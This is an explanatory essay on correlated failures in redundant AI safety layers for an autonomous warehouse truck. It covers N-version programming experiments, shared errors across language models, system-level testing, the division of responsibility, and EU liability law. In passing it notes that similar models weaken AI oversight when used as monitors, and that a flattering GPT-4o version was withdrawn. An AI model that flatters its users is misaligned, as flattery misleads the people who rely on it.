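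In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested how common such errors are. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million test cases.

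Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. The published failure rates imply that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. The difference is 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

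The shared faults came from the same gaps in knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and every time the second failed, the first did too.

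Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it doesn't work. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The researchers combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. For neural networks,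 training data take the place of a specification, so gaps in shared data can cause several networks to make the same errors.

Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68 percent never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring what share of the improvement expected under independence a vote achieves. For these averages, the share is about two thirds. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million cases, so 131 failures is several hundred times as many as a safety calculation assuming independence would predict.

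### Models that make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors grow more alike as models become more capable. If a truck maker replaces the models in both layers with better ones, the layers may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

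These results apply only partly to the truck. When the network and a second model both miss a person, they always give the same wrong answer, "free aisle", because it is the only one possible. The risk depends on how often they miss the same person. Two other experiments are more relevant to this risk. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

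The results are less discouraging for models that monitor robots. *FailBench* (2026) tested how well vision-language models judge whether a robot has completed its task, and most of them erred on different samples. It cites an overlap of 0.28 between sets of errors, where 1 would mean identical sets. But if two models make equally many errors, an overlap of 0.28 means that 44 percent of each model's errors are also made by the other. Some of these shared errors are due to chance, because the models err often. Combining the three best models raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.78.

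These experiments make independence a poor default assumption, although none of them gives a beta factor for the truck. A maker who assumes independence should have to produce evidence for it.

### How weak a correlation has to be

The Fraunhofer catalog by Poretschkin and colleagues requires such evidence where functional safety measures and model-level detectors complement each other. The documentation must show that their tests "only correlate weakly with each other", so that the risk of a joint failure is manageable. The catalog sets no figure for "weakly", which leaves room for a serious mistake.

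Suppose the network and the scanner each miss one person in 1,000, and a tenth of those misses coincide. The correlation coefficient between their misses is then about 0.1, which is weak by the standards of most statistics textbooks. But both miss the same person in 100 of every million encounters, compared with one if their misses were independent. For rare failures, the maker should therefore report the number of joint misses instead of a correlation.

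*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes a measure that does this object by object. The measure, *coverage*, is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, averaged over the images. Suppose one network misses 20 of the 1,000 people in a test, another misses 30, and both miss the same 12. If their misses were independent, they would share 0.6 on average. No voting rule can find those 12 people, because neither network detected them, so coverage is at most 98.8 percent. Nagao and Machida also count detections of objects that aren't there as errors, but the truck maker should keep these separate, since detecting a person who isn't there only makes the truck stop.

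For the detector, the maker can avoid estimating β by running it on the network's real errors. The share it misses is the conditional probability in the formula, whatever the causes. But these errors are slow to collect. At one miss per 1,000 people and 100 encounters a day, the fleet needs almost three years to produce 100 of them. If the detector then misses 14, its true miss rate on such errors could still be between about 8 and 22 percent. Staged scenes produce errors much faster but cover only foreseen situations.

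### Testing the whole chain

Even good measurements of each layer don't show that the layers work together. Besides the tests that deliberately trigger each detector, Poretschkin and colleagues require a test of the complete machine before it goes into operation. On the truck, the whole series could run in four steps:

1. **Trigger each detector on purpose.** The testers show the camera a smoke-filled aisle, freeze its image and delay the network's results. A good network may never report 400 people by itself, so they insert this false output behind it.
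2. **Follow the reaction to the end.** They measure the time and distance from the start of the fault to standstill and compare them with the budget of 2 seconds and 3 metres.
3. **Force the passage to the safe state.** An alarm for unfamiliar images should slow the truck and, after one second, stop it. The testers let the alarm last 0.9 seconds, then 1.1, and then add a second fault while the truck is already in slow mode.
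4. **Test the finished truck in the warehouse.** It drives towards dummies in the real aisles, with its normal load, floor and lighting, and the testers set off every relevant fault again.

The last step can give a false sense of security, because one layer can hide the failure of another. If a dummy in a reflective suit stands in the aisle and the truck stops, the scanner alone may have triggered the stop while the network and the detector both failed. The testers need to read the logs of every layer after each run. They should also repeat the run with the scanner switched off to learn what would happen if it broke.

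Multiplying the scores of the parts can't replace these tests. Suppose the detector flags 95 percent of the network's errors and the brakes work in 99.9 percent of trials. Multiplying these gives a safe stop for about 95 percent of errors. But if one alarm in five comes when the truck is already too close, the figure is 76 percent. Neither component test would show this, because the detector's test counted late alarms as successes and the brake test began with a timely alarm. The detector may also face different inputs from those in its test. If it scored 95 percent on smoke and overturned forklifts, its score on people the network overlooks is still unknown.

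Multiplying the layers' failure rates greatly reduces the testing needed, but it is valid only if the layers fail independently. According to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), a study of test data for automated driving, two independent networks could in the best case reduce the required test images from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. Proving independence requires data about joint failures, which are the rarest events. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence between separately written programs at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. The truck's target is less demanding, but the operator still needs about 60,000 encounters without a joint miss, or 600 days, to show with 95 percent confidence that the network and detector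 jointly miss fewer than 5 people in 100,000.

### When another layer is worth its cost

Every layer that can stop the truck will sometimes stop it unnecessarily. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that a monitor should ideally make the system safer without making it less available. Designers can get closer to this ideal by choosing how many sensors must agree before the truck stops. Suppose three sensors each miss 1 percent of people and give a false alarm in 1 percent of empty aisles.

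| The truck stops if | People missed, independent failures | People missed, 10% of misses shared by all | False alarms, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports a person | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 3.0% |
| Two of three do | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| All three do | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.0001% |

If the sensors fail independently, the majority rule misses 300 times as many people as the most cautious rule. With shared failures, it misses only about a fifth more, because most of the people missed under either rule are invisible to all three sensors. The majority rule also still avoids nearly all the false stops. These results favour voting, but they assume that every pair of sensors is equally likely to fail together. If two of the three are cameras with similar networks and both miss the contractor, they will outvote the laser scanner that has detected the contractor. At short range, the scanner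 should therefore be able to stop the truck alone.

Knight and Leveson point out that redundancy can even reduce a system's overall reliability, because extra layers add components that can fail. Six layers also form 15 pairs, and the two layers in any pair might interfere with each other. For example, a roll-back that restores the network without its matching detector repairs one layer but disables another.

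A less obvious problem is that people start to rely on the next layer. Knight and Leveson recount arguments from the early 1980s that voting would allow each program to be less reliable, and even a suggestion that companies could order software by post from hobbyists. The truck's developers might similarly accept a network that misses three people in 1,000 instead of one, because they expect the detector to catch the errors. With the same detector and the same shared part, joint failures rise from 14.5 to 43.5 in 100,000. That is still fewer than the 100 in 100,000 for the original network alone, but about a third of the detector's benefit is lost. In Uber's test car, the last layer was an operator who began to brake only after the collision.

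Whether a layer is worth adding depends on how well it catches the cases that all the existing layers miss. In a million encounters, the truck's network and detector both miss the same 145 people. A second network on the same camera might recognise people better than any other part of the truck but find only 30 percent of these 145, leaving about 100. A laser scanner can't tell a person from a pallet, but if it misses only 3 percent of the 145, about four remain.

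## Who is responsible for detection, reaction and roll-back

Poretschkin and colleagues assign the detection of errors at model level to reliability. They assign the choice of reaction, and the tests that show it works, to functional safety, even when the alarm comes from the model. This division follows what each group knows. Whether the truck needs a laser scanner, for example, depends on which people the network overlooks, which only its developers know, and on how quickly the truck brakes, which only the safety engineers know.

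The documentation for reliability and for functional safety must refer to each other. Under reliability, developers record which reaction follows each detection and use that reaction to determine the maximum time allowed for detection. Under functional safety, they include the same detections in their risk analysis and justify the reaction to each. Problems that can't be solved under either heading go into an overall assessment of all six dimensions, where developers must account for the remaining risk.

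Developers may skip the risk areas of the safety dimension if their application has a low need for protection. The need is low if a malfunction can at worst cause medium financial damage, as with a program that composes music. Even then, developers must examine functional safety "appropriately" if their measures against errors at model level relate to it.

Suppose an office program sorts invoices, and a detector passes unreadable ones to a clerk. Nobody gets hurt if the program makes a mistake. But if the detector flags 40 invoices a day and the clerk can check only 25, the backlog grows by 75 every working week, however good the detector is. The exception is the only reason anyone has to ask whether the clerk can keep up. The catalog doesn't specify how thorough an "appropriate" examination must be.

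For both risk areas, Poretschkin and colleagues specify documents, processes and tests, but not which person or company has to supply them. The catalog's size also makes it harder to connect the two areas. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls it the most comprehensive guideline of its kind but cumbersome, because developers looking for every measure on data, for example, have to consult all six dimensions. Someone tracing a single alarm on the truck has to consult at least two dimensions.

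### Gaps between the two sides

A detector's alarm can go unread even when both teams' files look complete. For example, the network's developers might add a warning signal to the truck's data connection and document it, while the programmers of the control software work from an older list of signals, so their software never reads the new one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes a similar problem when people and machines share control, because each party may expect the other to act. The survey recommends recording who or what was in control, when control passed to another party and whether that party accepted it.

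The safety engineers may also design the reaction for a better detector than the one they have. Suppose they assume it flags 95 percent of the people the network misses, but the true figure is 60 percent. If the network misses one person in 1,000 and the fleet has 100 encounters a day, both will miss someone every 25 days on average, instead of every 200. Tests of the reaction won't reveal this, because each test starts with an alarm.

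A small change can make a correct design incorrect. Suppose warehouse staff complain about needless stops, and a developer raises the detector's threshold from 10 to 12. The detector used to detect a person in unusual clothing 6 metres ahead of the truck, but now does so only at 4 metres. The truck needs 3 metres to stop, so it still passes a test with a stationary dummy. However, a person walking towards the truck covers another 3 metres while it is stopping, and the truck hits them. The developer has reduced the false alarms as requested, but the safety engineer's calculation still uses the 6-metre detection distance.

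A roll-back can invalidate the safety evidence in the same way if the technician restores the old network but forgets its speed limit. If the restored version 6 recognises people at 5 metres instead of 6 metres, the top speed has to fall from 2 to about 1.6 metres per second.

The old test results also need a second look. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria, point out that statistical tests hold only for the exact parameters tested. Version 6 has its own results, but they come from the warehouse as it was then. For a model f, the white paper limits how far the error rate can move when the inputs change from a distribution p to a distribution q:

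|err_p(f) − err_q(f)| ≤ d(p, q)

The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of inputs. If version 6 overlooked one person in 1,000 in its tests, and d is 0.5 percent, it could now overlook as many as six in 1,000 in the worst case, assuming the correct answer for each image hasn't changed. When errors are rare, even a small shift in the inputs makes the old test result weak evidence of the current error rate.

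Testing each new version afresh also increases the risk that a bad one passes by luck. If an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing each test, and the developers submit ten such versions, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one gets through. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest the *fallback procedure*, which divides the total permitted risk among the planned versions. With 5 percent for five versions, the first may have a 1 percent chance of passing wrongly. If it passes, its 1 percent is added to the second version's share, making 2 percent. If it fails, the second version gets only its own 1 percent. This works only if somebody counts the failed attempts, and that shouldn't be the team that wants its version released.

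### Who decides what on the truck

Suppose a supplier trains the network, a truck maker builds it into the vehicle, and the warehouse operator runs the fleet. One possible division of the decisions looks like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Who must agree first | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector threshold | Supplier's reliability engineer | Maker's safety engineer | Misses per encounter and false alarms |
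| Reaction to each alarm | Maker's safety engineer | Supplier and operator | Reaction, aim and escalation |
| Time budget | Maker's safety engineer | Supplier, for the detection time | Measured duration of each phase |
| Release of a version | Maker's release manager | Both engineers | Complete package and all tests, including failed ones |
| Roll-back order | Maker's release manager | Maker's safety engineer | Reason, restored package and speed limit |
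| Restart | Operator's shift supervisor | Maker's safety engineer, after a roll-back | Cause removed and truck checked |

The table doesn't list who may stop a truck because anyone in the warehouse should be able to do so without asking. Stopping a truck unnecessarily delays work by a few minutes, whereas someone can be injured if a truck is wrongly restarted.

Software can implement part of the table. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a robot check before each task whether the evidence that it can perform the task safely is still valid. The truck could compare its network, threshold and speed limit with the approved package and refuse to drive if any of them differs. With this check, 50 trucks would have refused to drive the morning after the developer raised the threshold to 12, and the safety engineer would have heard about it.

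### Separate safety cases or a single one

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, requires a *development interface agreement* when a carmaker has a supplier develop safety-related parts. The agreement records which company carries out each safety activity, what documents they exchange and who is responsible on each side.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies this division to AI. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge, engineers first derive safety requirements for the vehicle under ISO 26262. They then allocate some of these requirements to the AI system and develop it under ISO/PAS 8800.

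This arrangement lets specialists work on what they understand. The supplier can sell one network to several truck makers without studying each maker's brakes, and a maker can replace the brakes without retraining the network. If something goes wrong, the agreement shows what each party promised.

But the maker must be able to state what it needs from the network as a number. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into such targets. Nobody has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under certain conditions and otherwise rely on a human driver.

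The truck has the same difficulty, because the permissible miss rate for its network depends on the rest of the truck, and a change to either can alter what the other has to achieve. Suppose the maker accepts one injury per million missions. Those missions involve 20,000 encounters with people, and if the network and detector together miss 14.5 people in 100,000, they miss about three. The maker meets its target only if no more than one of the three is hurt, which depends on the truck's speed, bumper and scanner. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* therefore calls for repeated feedback between the AI system and the vehicle's safety concept.

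UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, takes the integrated approach. It calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the complete product is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the truck, the claim "it stops before touching a person" would depend on claims about the network, the detector, the time budget and the brakes. Anyone who changes the threshold can see which claims the change affects. UL 4600 also calls for indicators that show during operation when a claim no longer holds.

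The case for integration is that the whole machine can hurt people even when each part passes its own tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* attributes such failures to incompatible assumptions, interfaces or constraints. The threshold of 12 is an example, since neither the detector nor the brakes had a fault.

However, a single safety case requires details about the model's training data and weaknesses that a supplier may not want to share with its customers, and it must be revisited after every retraining. The method is also incomplete. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that earlier work on safety arguments for machine learning did not fully explore how those arguments fit into the safety case of the whole system.

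In practice, the two approaches overlap. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 itself begins with a safety argument. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents FAME, a monitor for AI components, as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The violations it logs also help developers refine the model, so the same software serves both approaches.

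The truck maker would do best to keep one safety case for the whole truck, with the supplier's work as a separate part. The supplier could keep its training data secret, but it would have to guarantee a miss rate per encounter and a detection time, and state the conditions under which both hold. It would also have to announce any change to these before delivering a new version.

### Legal duties in the European Union

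The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets several duties that concern the link between detection and reaction. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article mentions back-up and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, so they aren't required in every case. Article 14 requires human oversight, including, where appropriate, a way to stop the system in a safe state.

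Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to monitor it. If the organisation has reason to suspect a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale. None of these articles expressly requires a roll-back.

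Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| Rules | What they cover here | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
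| Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines and their controls | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment | Robustness, oversight, supply chain, users' duties | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | The same | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Robustness, oversight, monitoring after sale | By 2 August 2028 |

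The Omnibus left Article 72's original date of August 2026 unchanged, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start on the later dates.

The same Omnibus removed machines from most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Articles 14 and 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list does not include Articles 25 and 26. A medical device maker will therefore have a legal right to a written agreement with its AI supplier, and the European Union has added fines for breaches of this requirement. The truck maker can't count on an equivalent rule and should secure the same information by contract.

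The truck's network may not even count as high-risk. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine needs an assessment by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but it is debatable whether that includes a network that stops learning before delivery.

The maker has duties in any case. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. It requires that a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Machines must also keep a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. A roll-back is such an upload, so it belongs in the log. Harmonised standards on AI under the regulation don't exist yet, but its essential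 requirements still apply in full, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* emphasises.

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, determines who pays if these precautions fail. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates, even if it does not supply them.

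Suppose the truck that hit the contractor was delivered new in 2027 with version 6. The maker couldn't escape liability by arguing that the truck was safe when it left the factory, because the maker later supplied version 7. If the maker had known about the weakness and left version 7 running, its failure to correct it would also count against it. The network's supplier can also be liable for a defective component, in which case the contractor may claim the full amount from either company. Their development agreement then affects how they share the cost. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so the operator would need a contract to recover the cost of crushed pallets.

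The 1985 directive still applies to trucks sold before the deadline. Since software is now a product in its own right, a version supplied later may fall under the new rules even on one of these trucks, but courts will have to settle that.

### Who may order a roll-back

The three companies have different information. The supplier may learn from another customer that version 7 misses reflective clothing, but it doesn't know how this truck brakes. The operator can see what happens in the aisles and stop the fleet immediately, but it can't judge whether version 6 works with the current camera. Only the truck maker has evidence for the complete truck, so it should choose which version to run.

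However, the maker may be unavailable on a Sunday night. It can approve certain earlier packages in advance, each with its own speed limit and permitted halls, and allow the operator's supervisor to activate them. The operator can then either run an approved older version or stop the fleet. It shouldn't be allowed to keep version 7 running in shared aisles on the grounds that version 6 stops too often for shiny pallets.

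Advance approval also protects the operator legally. Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A digital change counts as one if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a danger, and the machine then needs certain additional protective measures. An operator that restores version 6 from a private back-up risks taking on those duties, and can avoid that risk by activating an approved package instead.

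With an automatic trigger, people still decide on the roll-back, but they do so in advance. If the truck returns to version 6 after a failed self-test, the engineers who set this condition and the manager who approved it made the decision months earlier. They are responsible if the trigger is too sensitive or restores a version without its matching detector. The operator remains responsible for what it controls, such as switching the trigger off or ignoring its warnings. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against blaming only the component that produced the final visible error, because design, supervision and organisational decisions may all have contributed.

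Automatic systems from different companies can also work against each other, for example when the supplier's update server reinstalls version 7 every time the maker's monitor restores version 6. The contract has to specify which system takes precedence and who may re-release a withdrawn version.

### When the model is an online service

Rolling back to version 6 is possible only if somebody still has it. A truck's camera network runs on the truck, but the warehouse might also use a large language model on a provider's servers to turn spoken instructions into missions. The provider decides when to change or retire that model, and customers may have no copy of the earlier version. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI chose the timing and the replacement.

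*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024), a white paper from Fraunhofer IAIS, describes the handover of responsibility along the AI supply chain as a frequent practical problem. One example is a text-recognition service that assessors can't inspect. General-purpose models make the problem worse, and nobody can guarantee at deployment how an external system will behave later. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a study of language models in cars, distinguishes assurance by the model provider from assurance in the vehicle. It finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models.

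The customer also loses some detectors. Measuring how far an input is from the training data requires the model's internal features, which online services rarely expose. The customer is left mostly with checks of the output, such as whether the requested aisle exists and whether trucks may enter it.

A daily test can at least reveal an unannounced change. Suppose the model normally interprets 490 of 500 recorded instructions correctly, but one morning it gets only 470 right. A drop of more than six standard deviations would almost never happen by chance. The operator can then switch to a fixed menu of commands while the maker investigates.

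A product's maker can be liable for defects in a model that runs on a provider's servers, even if the maker has never been able to examine the model. The Product Liability Directive treats a digital service as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, and the maker can be liable for that component if it integrated the service or agreed to its integration. The provider may be liable too, but the injured person doesn't have to find out which of them made the mistake.

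The maker can reduce its dependence on the provider by paying for access to a fixed version or by keeping a smaller model on its own computers. Otherwise, whether it has a version to return to depends on how much notice the provider gives. If the provider gives 90 days' notice before switching off a version and the maker needs 120 days to test and approve the successor, the warehouse has no approved model for at least 30 days.
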